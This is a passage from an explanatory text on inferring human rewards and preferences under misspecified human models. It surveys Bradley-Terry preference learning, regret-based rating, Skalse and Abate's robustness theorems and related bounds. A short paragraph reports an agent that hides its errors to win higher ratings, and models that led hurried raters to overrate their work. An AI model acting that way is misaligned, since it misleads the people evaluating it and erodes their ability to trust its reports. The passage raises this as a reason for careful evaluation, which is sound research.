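| Range of scores, both kinds, average used | 32.1% | 66.2% |
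| Range of scores, both kinds, bottom used | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from using the bottom of the range, and learning a range did not help by itself. Using the bottom makes sense for jailbreaks, where one objection should be enough to reject a response. It could backfire with the grant, because most applicants don't want to read about it. The figures date from 2023 and describe reward models, not chatbots trained with them.

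Later work tries to separate the groups of raters, but *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that pairwise choices cannot in general identify them. If half the raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly, as it would if everyone chose at random. Asking each rater to rank all three would reveal the difference. Pairwise comparisons also cause problems for language models that predict events. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) notes that scores fitted to comparisons between outcomes reflect how often an outcome wins, not how often it happens.

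### Raters who judge decisions

Researchers also use the Bradley-Terry rule to learn from comparisons between short clips of behaviour, such as a robot's movements. They usually assume that raters score a clip by its partial return, the sum of the rewards in it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) that people instead judge a clip by how good the decisions in it are.

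Suppose a vehicle loses 1 point for every step until it reaches its destination. In one clip it takes two steps towards the destination, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the usual rule predicts that raters choose between them at random. Knox and colleagues instead use regret, the reward that a clip gives up compared with the best possible behaviour. When the result of each action is certain,

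regret = V\*(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V\*(end)),

where V\* is the most reward still available from a state. The first clip has a regret of 0 and the second has a regret of 4. Putting the negative of regret into the Bradley-Terry rule, with β = 1, predicts that raters choose the first clip 98% of the time.

Knox and colleagues tested both rules on 1,812 choices by 50 people, who compared clips of a delivery van in a 10 × 10 grid. The van gained 50 for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and lost a small amount on each road square. Participants first learned these rewards and drove the van themselves. The researchers excluded people who scored poorly on a test of the task's rules or preferred hitting a sheep.

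The regret rule had a log loss of 0.57 per choice, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for the choices people actually made, so regret predicted better but still left most of the variation unexplained. The regret rule also assumes that raters recognise the best behaviour when they see it. This assumption fails for a rater who is wrong about what the van can do, just as it does for the earlier rater who expected a robot to walk through a wall.

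The regret rule helped most when data were scarce. Knox and colleagues split the choices into sets of different sizes and learned a reward function from each. With about 180 choices or more, both rules always led to near-optimal driving. With about 90 or fewer, the regret rule did so more often than the partial-return rule. They had added some of the clips to help the partial-return rule, which did worse than random driving without those clips.

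In a follow-up, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, worked out what a learner ends up rewarding if it assumes partial return but people judge by regret. It learns the advantage of each action,

A\*(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V\*(s),

and uses it as if it were a reward. Surprisingly, this does no harm if the learner gets it exactly right. The best action in each state has an advantage of 0 and every other action has a negative one. A machine that maximises the total therefore always takes the best action. It also learns faster, because each step immediately shows whether the action was a mistake.

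With limited data, the highest learned advantage in a state may not be exactly 0. Comparisons between clips of equal length can't correct this, because adding the same amount to every step doesn't change the predicted choices. Adding 2, for example, would turn the vehicle's loss of 1 per step into a gain of 1, and the machine would then earn the most reward by never reaching its destination. One fix is to include clips that continue after the task has ended, with a reward of 0 for each of the extra steps. In simulations, this moved the highest advantages closer to 0 but not all the way. A more direct fix is to skip the reinforcement learning and take whichever action has the highest learned advantage.

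Knox and colleagues suggest that something similar explains why RLHF works for chatbots. Developers usually train a chatbot to maximise the score of each reply separately, as if the conversation ended there. This would be short-sighted if raters judged only a reply's immediate merit. If they judge by regret, the score already accounts for where the reply leads, and choosing the highest-scoring reply is correct. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence that people judge by regret comes from judgments of delivery routes, not conversations.

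### Whether the simple rule is good enough

Developers can use the Bradley-Terry rule without believing that it describes people accurately. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls it a local approximation that is useful because it leads to a simple training objective. The main argument for keeping the rule is that developers have used it successfully to build models such as ChatGPT and Llama 2. The results on regret and on harmless disagreement also show that a false rule can lead to the right policy.

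*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) claims that even slight departures from the rule sharply increase the data needed. For n responses, the number of comparisons rises from roughly n log n to n² / γ², where γ is the largest error in the predicted choice probabilities. But this formula requires more data as the error gets smaller, so it can't show how much harm a small error does. The paper says its result doesn't make RLHF or DPO useless.

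Knox and colleagues say their results don't make the partial-return rule safe, because a machine may still learn to end tasks too early or never end them. A bigger weakness of the practical argument is that it often relies on people's approval of the finished system. In the CUDA example, the agent that hides its errors gets higher ratings and does worse work, so approval would count as evidence for the rule in a case where the rule fails. Lang and Forré cite a 2024 experiment in which language models led people with limited time or expertise to overrate the models' answers and programs. A fair test of the rule therefore needs a measure of quality that the raters' mistakes don't affect, such as whether the program runs correctly on cases the raters never saw.

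## What can be guaranteed in the worst case

A false human model sometimes leads to the right policy anyway, as it can when raters judge clips by regret and the learner assumes partial return. To rely on this, a designer would need to know in advance which errors are harmless. Skalse and Abate worked this out for the standard human models in their 2023 paper. Their theorems hold for any algorithm based on a given model, because they use only the equation for what the machine ends up inferring:

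f(R′) = g(R\*).

As before, R\* is what the person wants, g is the rule she follows, f is the human model, and R′ is the reward function the machine infers from unlimited data. Skalse and Abate ask how far g can differ from f before R′ stops being a good guide to R\*.

### When two reward functions amount to the same thing

R′ doesn't have to equal R\*. Doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change what the person should do. Skalse and Abate therefore use two standards. The weaker one requires only that R′ have the same optimal policies as R\*. The stronger one also requires R′ to rank all other policies in the same order, which matters when a machine can't carry out the best policy and has to choose among the rest.

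A model f is robust to g if R′ and R\* are equivalent, by the chosen standard, whenever they satisfy the equation. The model must also lead to an equivalent reward function when it is correct, and be able to reproduce anything a person who follows g might do.

Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number leaves the order of policies unchanged. So does potential shaping, which moves reward from one step to another:

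R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ is any function that gives a number to each state. When we add up the discounted rewards over a whole course of events, each γΦ(s′) cancels against the −Φ(s) of the following step. Only −Φ of the starting state remains, so every policy gains or loses the same amount.

For the woman outside the first café, going in has a reward of 1 and going into the second café has a reward of 2. With γ = 0.9, walking on has a Q of 1.8. Let Φ be 10 outside the second café and 0 everywhere else. The reward for the walk becomes 9 and the reward for the second café becomes −8, but walking on still has a Q of 9 − 0.9 × 8 = 1.8. A woman who loves the walk and dislikes the coffee would therefore behave exactly like one who only cares about the coffee.

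The third harmless change is to redistribute reward over next states. If an action can have several results, the reward for one of them can rise as long as the others fall enough to keep the average the same. Suppose the second café is open 80% of the time. It makes no difference whether the trip is worth 1 in either case, or 2 when the café is open and −3 when it is closed.

Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank policies the same way only if some combination of these three changes turns one into the other.

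### What the standard models tolerate

Suppose a model f meets the chosen standard when it is correct. Then f is robust to g exactly when a person who follows g always acts as f predicts for someone whose reward function is equivalent to that person's. Skalse and Abate use this fact to find every error to which each standard model is robust.

| Human model | Keeps the optimal policies if the person | Keeps the whole order if the person |
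|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice | Follows the model exactly | No guarantee, even if the model is correct |
| Boltzmann-rational | Takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | Is Boltzmann-rational, with any β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Meets a condition with no simple description | Maximises causal entropy, with any weight α |

A wrong β is harmless because it only changes the scale of the inferred rewards. A wrong entropy weight has the same kind of effect.

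Other kinds of noise can preserve the best policy but distort the ranking of the rest. Suppose a woman picks the better of two options 80% of the time, however much is at stake. She chooses between two medicines, one worth 100 more to her than the other, and between two mugs, one worth 0.1 more. A machine that assumes Boltzmann-rational choice with β = 1 infers a difference of ln 4, or about 1.39, in both cases. It correctly identifies the medicine and the mug she prefers. But if it could get her only one of her preferred items, it would have no reason to choose the medicine over the mug.

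The optimality model is more fragile. If someone always chooses the best option, her choices reveal only which options are best, so any change in her behaviour implies a different set of best options. Even a correct optimality model can't recover her full ranking of the options, because a woman who always takes the better medicine and the better mug never shows which choice matters more to her.

The guarantee for the Boltzmann model holds under many kinds of random error, but only if the best action is the most likely one in every state. A systematic bias can easily violate this condition. The woman who never notices the new café violates it every morning, and a naive diner who wants to eat at the vegetarian café violates it on reaching the donut shop.

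A person who maximises causal entropy can break it too. Suppose one street has a single café worth 2 to her, and another has three cafés worth 1.5 each. With γ = 0.9 and α = 1, she takes the street with three cafés 63% of the time, because the entropy bonus rewards having more options. A machine that assumes Boltzmann-rational choice infers that this street is better.

### A small error in the discount factor

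None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, by either standard. Skalse and Abate prove this for any model in which the harmless changes leave behaviour the same, a condition that most sensible models meet. For the discount factor, the only exception is an environment where actions don't affect what happens next.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, explain the problem with an example much like the two cafés. A person can go straight to the end or pass through a middle state on the way. We can fill in the numbers from the café example. The woman's real γ is 0.9, but the machine assumes 0.89. From her behaviour it learns that walking on is worth 0.8 more to her than going into the first café. If we keep the first café at 1, the machine can settle on any rewards that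 satisfy

reward for the walk + 0.89 × reward for the second café = 1.8.

| Reward for the walk | Reward for the second café | Value of walking on, γ = 0.89 | Value of walking on, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.02 | 1.80 | 1.82 |
| 50 | −54.2 | 1.80 | 1.26 |
| 90 | −99.1 | 1.80 | 0.81 |

Every row fits her behaviour perfectly. In the last row, the machine infers that she loves the walk and hates the coffee. Anyone who used these rewards with her real discount factor would send her to the first café, because 0.81 is less than 1. A smaller error in γ doesn't restore the guarantee, since a more extreme reward function would have the same effect.

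The error appears here only because the discount factor changes between inference and use. If the machine keeps planning with 0.89 outside the same two cafés, it still sends her to the second one, whichever row it chose. This holds for Boltzmann-rational people in general. When f(R′) = g(R\*), the machine's Q-values differ from the person's by at most a constant in each state, so the same actions are best under both. The theorem compares R′ and R\* under a single discount factor, so it doesn't account for this cancellation.

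A machine can't rely on the cancellation in a new environment, as the earlier delayed-reward example showed. Even a correct human model doesn't fully solve this problem. Skalse and Abate show that none of the standard models can guarantee the right optimal policies after the discount factor or the transition probabilities change.

Wrong transition probabilities cause the same problem through redistribution. Skalse and Abate imagine a slippery grid where a person who aims right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. Both give the opposite rewards for the mirror-image moves to the left, and nothing for moving straight up or down. No one could distinguish the two reward functions by observing behaviour on the slippery grid. But on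 a grid where people always move where they aim, the first gives a positive reward for going right, and the second gives a positive reward for going left.

If the person is wrong about the odds, as in the earlier gamble, a machine that reproduces her choices will also repeat her mistakes.

### Measuring the size of the error

In 2023, Skalse and Abate expected that a nearly correct discount factor γ would at least produce a similar ranking of policies. They couldn't test this because their two standards only classify reward functions as equivalent or not. For the 2024 paper, they needed a way to measure the distance between reward functions.

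Skalse and Abate argue that the obvious measure of error, Euclidean distance, can be badly misleading. Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the individual rewards, and Hong, Bhatia and Dragan use it. Rewards of 1 and 2 for the two cafés are more than 220 away from rewards of 100 and 200, although both pairs rank the policies identically. Rewards of 0.01 and 0.02 are less than 0.05 away from −0.01 and −0.02, which rank the policies in the opposite order.

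They instead use the STARC distance, which Skalse and colleagues had introduced in 2023. To calculate it, start with every reward function that potential shaping and redistribution can produce from R, and keep the one closest to zero. Then divide this by its Euclidean length, unless the length is zero, to get a standardised version s(R). The distance is half the Euclidean distance between two standardised versions:

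d(R₁, R₂) = ½ × ‖s(R₁) − s(R₂)‖.

The distance d(R₁, R₂) between two reward functions is 0 if they order all policies the same way and 1 if they order them in opposite ways. This distance also limits how much damage a wrong reward function can do. If a machine switches from one policy to another that R₂ rates at least as highly, its loss under R₁ is at most a constant times d(R₁, R₂) times the gap between the best and worst policies under R₁. The worst-case loss also has a matching lower limit, so a large distance means that some switch of this kind would cause a large loss under R₁.

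A distance of 0.5 is harder to interpret. Any reward function that prefers some policies to others is exactly 0.5 from one that is indifferent between all policies. If both reward functions have preferences, a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees under Skalse and Abate's formula, so a reward function at that distance may still have something in common with the true one. Skalse and Abate also describe reward functions 0.5 apart as nearly orthogonal, or roughly unrelated, but their formula puts orthogonal reward functions 0.71 apart.

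### People who almost fit the model

Skalse and Abate prove when a model guarantees that a person who behaves almost exactly as it predicts will cause only a small error. Let ε be the largest acceptable distance between R′ and R\*, and let δ be the largest difference between the person's policy and the predicted one. The model gives this guarantee exactly when any two reward functions more than ε apart produce policies more than δ apart.

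Two very different reward functions can produce nearly the same policy. A person with one of these goals could behave exactly as the model predicts for someone with the other, even though the model's predictions for the person's real goal are only slightly wrong. The machine would then infer the wrong goal.

They also prove that no continuous model gives the guarantee, for any ε below 1 and any δ above 0. A model is continuous if small changes in the rewards produce only small changes in behaviour, as in the Boltzmann and maximum-causal-entropy models. With β = 1, the woman walks on 50.2% of the time if the cafés are worth 0.01 and 0.02, and 49.8% of the time if they are worth −0.01 and −0.02. These policies are almost identical, but the STARC distance between the reward functions is 1.

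Ruling out very small rewards doesn't solve this, because potential shaping can make both reward functions larger without changing anyone's behaviour. But the argument requires a person whose wants hardly affect what she does, so it is most worrying for weak preferences, where a limited sample could easily suggest the wrong favourite even with a correct model.

The results for wrong parameters don't depend on preferences being weak. Skalse and Abate prove that any error in γ or in the transition probabilities, however small, rules out a guarantee below 0.5. The result for γ again requires an environment where actions matter.

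The proof for γ starts with behaviour that fits two opposite goals. Suppose the walk is worth −0.9, the second café 1 and the first café nothing. With γ = 0.9 the woman is indifferent, because −0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 0. She is also indifferent if we reverse all the signs. But with γ = 0.89, the original rewards favour the first café and the reversed ones favour the second, so the two sets of rewards are a distance of 1 apart. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, so the machine must give the same answer for both, and no single answer can be closer than 0.5 to both. Adding large multiples of these rewards to any other reward function gives similar pairs for people who aren't indifferent.

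### How much the theorems cover

These theorems concern the worst case over every possible reward function, so a single bad pair breaks a guarantee. In the café table, the bad case arises only if the machine infers that walking past a café has 90 times the reward of the coffee inside. With the first café's reward kept at 1, the ranking stays the same as long as the inferred reward for the walk is below 73. If the machine assumed a γ of 0.8 instead of 0.89, that limit would fall to 8.2. The size of the error in γ therefore matters once the designer limits the rewards the machine considers.

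Skalse and Abate acknowledge that such limits may remove the counterexamples. If only one transition in the environment can carry a reward, for example, a wrong discount factor no longer affects which policies are best. They also suggest a probabilistic version of their approach. If a set of plausible reward functions contains the true one with 95% probability, and the machine chooses from this set whenever it can, a guarantee for the set holds with at least 95% probability. The set has to be right, however, because a designer who assumes that nobody enjoys the walk will misread anyone who does.

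Limiting the rewards a machine can infer can also help reveal a wrong model. With no limits, the Boltzmann model can reproduce any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, so a perfect fit in one environment is no evidence that the model is correct. The poor fit in the earlier example with both immediate and delayed choices appeared only because the machine could adjust one value. The theorems don't cover what a machine infers in such cases, because they apply only to models that can fit the behaviour exactly.

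These results also assume unlimited data. This makes the negative results stronger, since more observations can't restore the guarantee, but the positive results weaker, since a machine that has seen only a few choices may not be able to identify the action the person takes most often.

Skalse and Abate (2024) combine the work on identifiability and misspecification and show that most of their analysis carries over to more general definitions. The theorems don't imply that a slightly wrong discount factor γ usually leads to a badly wrong goal, but a designer who wants to rule out that outcome needs evidence about which rewards are plausible.

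### People whose patience changes

All these results assume that the person discounts future rewards by a constant factor, but psychologists have found that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, study what a machine can learn about such people when its model of them is correct.

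In one example, a woman can buy a gym membership, which has a reward of −1, or go home, which has a reward of 0. If she buys it, she can then either go home or exercise, which has a reward of −16 and is followed one step later by benefits of 30. She discounts a reward t steps away by dividing it by 1 + t. Before buying, she values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so buying the membership looks worthwhile. Once she has it, she values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home.

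A naive discounter buys the membership and doesn't use it, while a sophisticated one foresees this and never buys it. Skalse and Abate add a resolute discounter, who sticks to her plan and exercises. All three would behave alike under exponential discounting, where the discount factor is constant, because it is the only kind of discounting that never produces such changes of mind.

They then build a noisy version of each type by putting its Q-values into the Boltzmann rule. For all three types, they prove that behaviour generally does not determine what the person would do with a different discount function. In almost any environment, for any reward function, there is another that produces the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under a constant discount factor γ. The exception is when γ equals the weight the person gives to a reward one step away, though the problem can still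 arise in some environments. The proofs cover only tasks that end within a fixed number of steps, because hyperbolic discounting can make the total reward infinite in tasks that never end.

We can construct such a pair for a naive discounter at the gym:

| | Woman A | Woman B |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the membership | −1 | 1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −2 |
| Enjoying the benefits | 30 | 2 |
| Chance of buying, β = 1 | 73% | 73% |
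| Chance of exercising after buying, β = 1 | 27% | 27% |
| Value of exercising after buying, with constant γ = 0.9 | 11 | −0.2 |

Woman A would benefit greatly from exercising but gives in to the temptation to go home. Woman B likes owning a membership and has little to gain from using it. If γ = 0.9 is the right standard for their long-term interests, an assistant should encourage A to exercise and leave B alone. It can't tell them apart by watching them at this gym, even though it knows exactly how both discount. It would need other evidence, such as their own accounts of what they like about the membership.

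## When small errors in the model stay small

The worst-case theorems don't show how often a slightly wrong human model leads to a badly wrong goal. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), Hong, Bhatia and Dragan ask when a more accurate human model is sure to give a more accurate reward function. They prove that a more accurate model doesn't guarantee this in general, but does if the person's behaviour responds strongly enough to what she wants.

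They measure the error in the human model by the KL divergence between what the person does and what the model predicts for someone with her real reward function. They measure the error in the inferred reward by the squared Euclidean distance between the inferred and true reward parameters.

### A disagreement about the observed actions only

The negative theorem applies to continuous actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. The model can be arbitrarily close to a person's actual rule for choosing actions, and the squared error in the inferred reward can still be more than half its largest possible value.

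In the proof, the two rules differ only at the actions in the data. A rule for continuous actions gives each action a probability density. Maximum likelihood uses only the densities of the actions the machine observed. The KL divergence averages over all the actions the person might have taken, so differences at a few isolated points hardly affect it.

A one-step choice, which researchers call a bandit problem, is enough to show the effect. Suppose a woman pours between 0 and 1 units of milk into her coffee. In the machine's model, the probability density of pouring an amount a is 2a if she likes a lot of milk and 2(1 − a) if she likes a little. After she pours 0.3, 0.4 and 0.45, the machine's odds are about 4 to 1 that she likes a little.

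She actually likes a lot, and her rule is almost the same as the model, but for someone who likes a lot, its density is ten times higher within a millionth of a unit of each of those three amounts. A machine using her actual rule would give odds of about 234 to 1 that she likes a lot. Yet the KL divergence between her rule and the model is less than 0.0001, and narrower spikes would bring it arbitrarily close to zero.

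The chance that three pours all land on the spikes is about 1 in 10 trillion, and on any other data the two rules would lead to almost the same conclusion. Hong and colleagues call such biases adversarial. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every possible person and data set, but it gives little reason to expect this failure. The example also fails when there are only a few possible actions, because making one of them ten times more likely would change the KL divergence a great deal.

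### A guarantee that depends on curvature

For the positive theorem, imagine a graph of the log-probability that the model gives to the person's actions, plotted against the reward parameters. The machine chooses the highest point. Hong and colleagues assume that the graph is strongly concave with constant c, which means that it curves downwards in every direction at least as sharply as a parabola with second derivative −c. It is then a single rounded hill with no flat stretches. Under this assumption,

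expected squared error ≤ (2 / c) × average KL divergence,

where the average is over the situations in the data.

The proof is short if data are unlimited. Because the hill curves by at least c everywhere, a point at distance D from the top is at least cD²/2 below it. No rule predicts the person better than her own, and the model with the true parameters falls short of her rule by exactly the KL divergence. The true parameters are therefore at most that far below the top, so if D is their distance from it, cD²/2 is at most the KL divergence. Hong and colleagues also require the person's rule to be concave, but this version of the argument needs concavity only for the model.

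We can apply the bound to the earlier example of a delayed reward. A person with γ = 0.5 and β = 4 values an item at θ = 3, and she chooses between 1 unit now and the item after two steps. We set c to the smallest curvature between the inferred θ and the true θ.

| γ the machine assumes | Inferred θ | KL divergence at θ = 3 | Squared error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 2.88 | 0.0015 | 0.0136 | 0.0138 |
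| 0.6 | 2.08 | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 3.60 | 4.30 | 211 |

When the assumed γ is nearly right, the error is small and the bound is very close to it. The bound in the last row is useless because c is tiny. A machine that assumes γ = 0.9 predicts that someone with θ = 3 will take the delayed item 99.7% of the time, and raising θ further could hardly change that prediction, so the graph is almost flat there.

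A designer cannot calculate the KL divergence in this table from the data. In every row, the machine's predictions at its inferred θ match the person's choices perfectly, but the theorem uses the divergence at the true θ, which the machine is meant to infer. To measure that divergence, researchers need people whose reward functions they already know.

*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) applies the same kind of argument to a machine's mistakes about hidden facts. The learner has to estimate the state of the world from incomplete observations, using an imperfect model of how the world changes. With suitable tuning, the resulting bias in the reward shrinks with the square root of the error in those estimates, so halving the bias requires cutting the error to a quarter.

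### What the condition rules out

The condition fails if two very different goals explain the same behaviour. Suppose a woman can go home, which is worth 1 to her, or walk down a street with a sweet shop and a pickle shop at the far end. The sweet shop is worth θ and the pickle shop is worth −θ, so θ measures how much she prefers sweet things to sour ones. She plans to visit the sweet shop if θ is 3 and the pickle shop if θ is −3. With γ = 0.9 and β = 1, she takes the street 85% of the time in both cases, compared with 27% if θ is 0.

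If the machine sees only whether she takes the street, the graph of how well each θ fits has two peaks, at 3 and −3. If weak additional evidence slightly favours 3, a small error in the human model could still make −3 fit better, and the inferred θ would jump from one peak to the other. Seeing which shop she enters would normally show which value is right.

Flat directions cause a different failure. In the café example, the machine can raise the reward for the walk and lower the reward for the second café without changing any prediction. The curvature in that direction is zero, so there is no positive c and the theorem does not apply.

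In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study this curvature for the maximum-causal-entropy model, where rewards are weighted sums of known features. Their measure of fit has no separate peaks, but it can have flat directions. These come from potential shaping, as in the café example, and from rewards in places the person can't reach. More demonstrations in the same environment don't help, because they contain no information about those directions.

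Even when c is positive, it may be very small. For example, a machine might infer the difference in value between two options from the choices of a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1. If the machine considers differences of up to 2, the factor 2/c is about 19. It rises to about 300 for differences of up to 5, and about 44,000 for differences of up to 10. As in the proof by Chan and colleagues, someone who almost always picks the better option reveals little about how much better it is.

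### Bounds for wrong beliefs and wrong patience

Hong and colleagues apply the theorem to two common mistakes. If the machine is wrong about what the person believes her actions lead to, the KL divergence is at most proportional to the error in the transition probabilities. If it is wrong about her discount factor, the divergence is at most proportional to the error in γ. Multiplying either bound by 2/c gives a bound on the squared error of the inferred reward. So as either mistake shrinks to zero, the error in the inferred reward does too, provided that c stays the same.

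The limits are very loose. With four actions, a maximum reward of 1, a true γ of 0.8 and an assumed γ of 0.9, the limit on the KL divergence is 40. A machine that had no information about the person and gave each action a probability of one quarter would have a divergence of at most ln 4, or about 1.39, whatever she did.

For a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 and rewards between 0 and 1, we can calculate a tighter limit on the KL divergence. A reward of 1 at every step has a discounted total of 10 if γ is 0.9 and 5 if γ is 0.8. Raising γ from 0.8 to 0.9 therefore raises each Q-value by between 0 and 5, which changes the logarithm of any choice probability by at most 5. The KL divergence is then also at most 5, but this limit is still far above 1.39. If the assumed γ is 0.9, the limit falls below 1.39 only when the true γ is above about 0.884.

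For wrong transition probabilities, the same reasoning gives

KL divergence ≤ γ × R_max / (1 − γ)² × d,

where R_max is the largest reward and d is the mismatch as Viano and colleagues measure it. This happens to be the same expression as their limit on the loss of a standard learner, and it grows just as quickly when the person looks far ahead. With γ = 0.9 and actions that go wrong 10% more often than she thinks, it equals 18. These formulas show what the error depends on, but a designer who wants to know its size has to measure it.

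### Grids, a spacecraft and ten players

Hong and colleagues tested how large the errors are in practice, using three gridworlds and *Lunar Lander*, the spacecraft game that Reddy and colleagues had used. Most of the people were simulated, so the researchers knew the true reward function and could vary the size of the bias. In *Lunar Lander*, one of the biases was that of a player still learning the game.

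They also fitted a model to the play of 10 real people. They then gave the machine a series of human models, ranging from a standard near-optimal one to the fitted one, and checked how the inferred reward changed.

Hong and colleagues report that their results support the positive theorem, under which the inferred reward gets closer to the true one as the human model gets closer to the person. Chan and colleagues' tests with the right type of bias but the wrong strength also support this conclusion.

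The test with real players is limited evidence. Ten people is a small group, and a model fitted to their play is not the same as the people. The series of models also approaches the fitted one along a single path. Good results on that path do not mean that every small error is harmless, because two models with the same KL divergence from a person can lead to very different rewards, as the milk example shows. Still, the path is realistic, because a designer who improves a human model with data from real people would probably move it in roughly this direction.

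### The dispute over what counts as a small error

Skalse and Abate make three objections to this work in their 2024 paper on sensitivity. The first is that Euclidean distance can be small between two reward functions that rank all policies in opposite orders, and large between two that rank them identically.

The bound is too pessimistic when equivalent reward functions are far apart. If the machine assumes β = 1 and the person's β is 2, it infers rewards of 2 and 4 for two cafés that are worth 1 and 2 to her. The squared distance is 5, but the machine still sends her to the right café.

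A small distance between two reward functions limits the loss from confusing them, even if they are opposites. If no inferred reward is wrong by more than e, the value of any policy is wrong by at most e / (1 − γ). A machine that picks the best policy under the inferred rewards therefore loses at most 2e / (1 − γ), as long as it plans with the person's real discount factor and transition probabilities. If the cafés are worth 0.01 and 0.02 to the woman and the machine gets the order wrong, she loses 0.008. Under STARC, the distance that Skalse and Abate prefer, this error counts as a complete failure because STARC ignores the overall scale of the rewards. Ignoring scale is right if nobody knows what it means, but absolute loss seems more useful if the scale reflects how much she cares.

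Skalse and Abate's second objection is that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward function fits the data best, although many usually fit equally well. Their third is that Hong and colleagues don't establish whether strong concavity holds in typical cases. These are largely the same problem, since a strongly concave graph can have only one highest point. Skalse and Abate say that Hong and colleagues acknowledge these limitations.

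A designer can avoid flat directions by letting the machine adjust only a few rewards and fixing the rest. The answer may then be unique but still wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that if the person does not follow the assumed rule, the reward implied by the model is still well defined but need not be her own. The designer can also check part of the concavity condition. Villin and colleagues estimate the curvature by simulating the behaviour that their model predicts. A check near the inferred reward reveals flat directions there, but in a model like the one for the two shops it could miss a second peak elsewhere.

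The two sets of theorems don't contradict each other. Skalse and Abate ask for a guarantee that covers every reward function the machine considers and every person who follows a given rule. Hong and colleagues bound the error for a person whose real choices are close to the model's predictions, in a problem where the data determine every reward parameter.

The café example fits both. A machine that assumes γ = 0.89 instead of 0.9 can infer that the woman loves the walk and hates the coffee if it is free to choose any reward for the walk. With the same mistake about γ, it infers 2.02 for a coffee that is worth 2 if the designer fixes the reward for the walk at its true value of 0. The second result is better because the designer knew enough about the walk to remove the flat direction. Fixing the walk's reward at the wrong value would have introduced a new error.

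### An expert who is slightly mistaken

Villin and colleagues avoid several of these objections. In their setting, the machine can choose the environment, such as a simulated road with more or less grip, in which an expert demonstrates a task. It picks environments that supply missing information about the reward, and ignores directions in which the data are uninformative. They measure error by the value the machine loses when it acts on the inferred reward, so the result doesn't depend on how distance between reward functions is defined.

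Their main theorems assume that the expert follows the maximum-causal-entropy model exactly. In an appendix, they allow an expert whose behaviour fits a reward function slightly different from her true one. Up to a constant factor, they prove that

loss ≤ estimation error + ε,

where the loss is the value that the machine gives up in any of the available environments. The estimation error shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The second term, ε, is the most value that the expert's own mistake costs her in any of those environments, and it remains however many demonstrations the machine sees. The machine therefore ends up roughly as good at the task as the person it learned from.

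One of their examples is an expert who is more or less random than the machine assumes. The limit on ε grows with the square of the relative error, so it is four times as high for a 20% mistake about her randomness as for a 10% mistake. This is more reassuring than the bounds for γ, though Skalse and Abate had already shown that this kind of mistake does not change the ranking of policies.

The formal guarantee covers only very small mistakes. It requires the distance between the two reward functions, leaving out the directions that no environment reveals, to be at most 1 / R, where

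R = η × B × H × (H + 1).

Here η sets how reliably the expert chooses, B is the largest size of the features and H is the number of steps. In the experiments η is 20, B is 1 and H is 100, so R is 202,000. The reward parameters can have a length of up to 1, and the theorem only covers mistakes by the expert that move them by at most about 0.000005. The method may tolerate much larger mistakes, because proofs of this kind often use very conservative constants.

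The same slightly wrong reward function must also explain the expert's behaviour in every environment. A person who discounts more steeply than the machine assumes may not meet this condition. In the earlier example of a delayed reward, no single value for the item fits both her immediate and her delayed choices.

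## Learning the human model instead of assuming it

A machine could avoid inferring wrong goals from a wrong human model by learning the model from behaviour, along with the reward function, but it can't learn both from data alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that any behaviour fits many combinations of goals and planning rules, including combinations with opposite goals. The useful question is therefore how little a designer has to add to the data.

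### Three explanations of one walk

Let p be the rule that turns a person's reward function R into a policy, meaning what she would do in every state. A pair (p, R) explains a policy π if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann give the machine the person's full policy, which is the best data it could have, and construct three pairs that explain it.

| Explanation | Reward function | Rule |
|---|---|---|
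| Fully rational | 1 for whatever she does in each state, 0 for anything else | Take the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Fully anti-rational | −1 for whatever she does in each state, 0 for anything else | Take the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| No preferences | 0 for everything | Follow π, whatever the rewards |

Under the first pair, the woman who walks past one café and enters another is doing exactly what she wants. Under the second, she always does what she hates most. Under the third, she has no preferences and walks that way anyway.

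A rule that ignores its input, like the one in the last row, fits any reward function, so behaviour alone rules out none of them. Suppose each café could be worth anything from −1 to 1. The worst mistake, choosing a café worth −1 over one worth 1, loses 2. A machine that can't rule anything out does best by tossing a coin, and it still loses 1 on average if one café is worth −1 and the other 1. In the general version, which Armstrong and Mindermann take from earlier work by Everitt and colleagues, there is some reward function under which the machine's loss is at least half the largest possible, whatever it does.

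This is worse than the ambiguity under a known rule, where the candidates at least agree on what is best for her in the environment where the machine observed her.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

When several theories fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. One measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity (K), the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. The three pairs seem merely to record everything the person does, so one might expect them to need longer programs than a sensible account of her tastes and biases.

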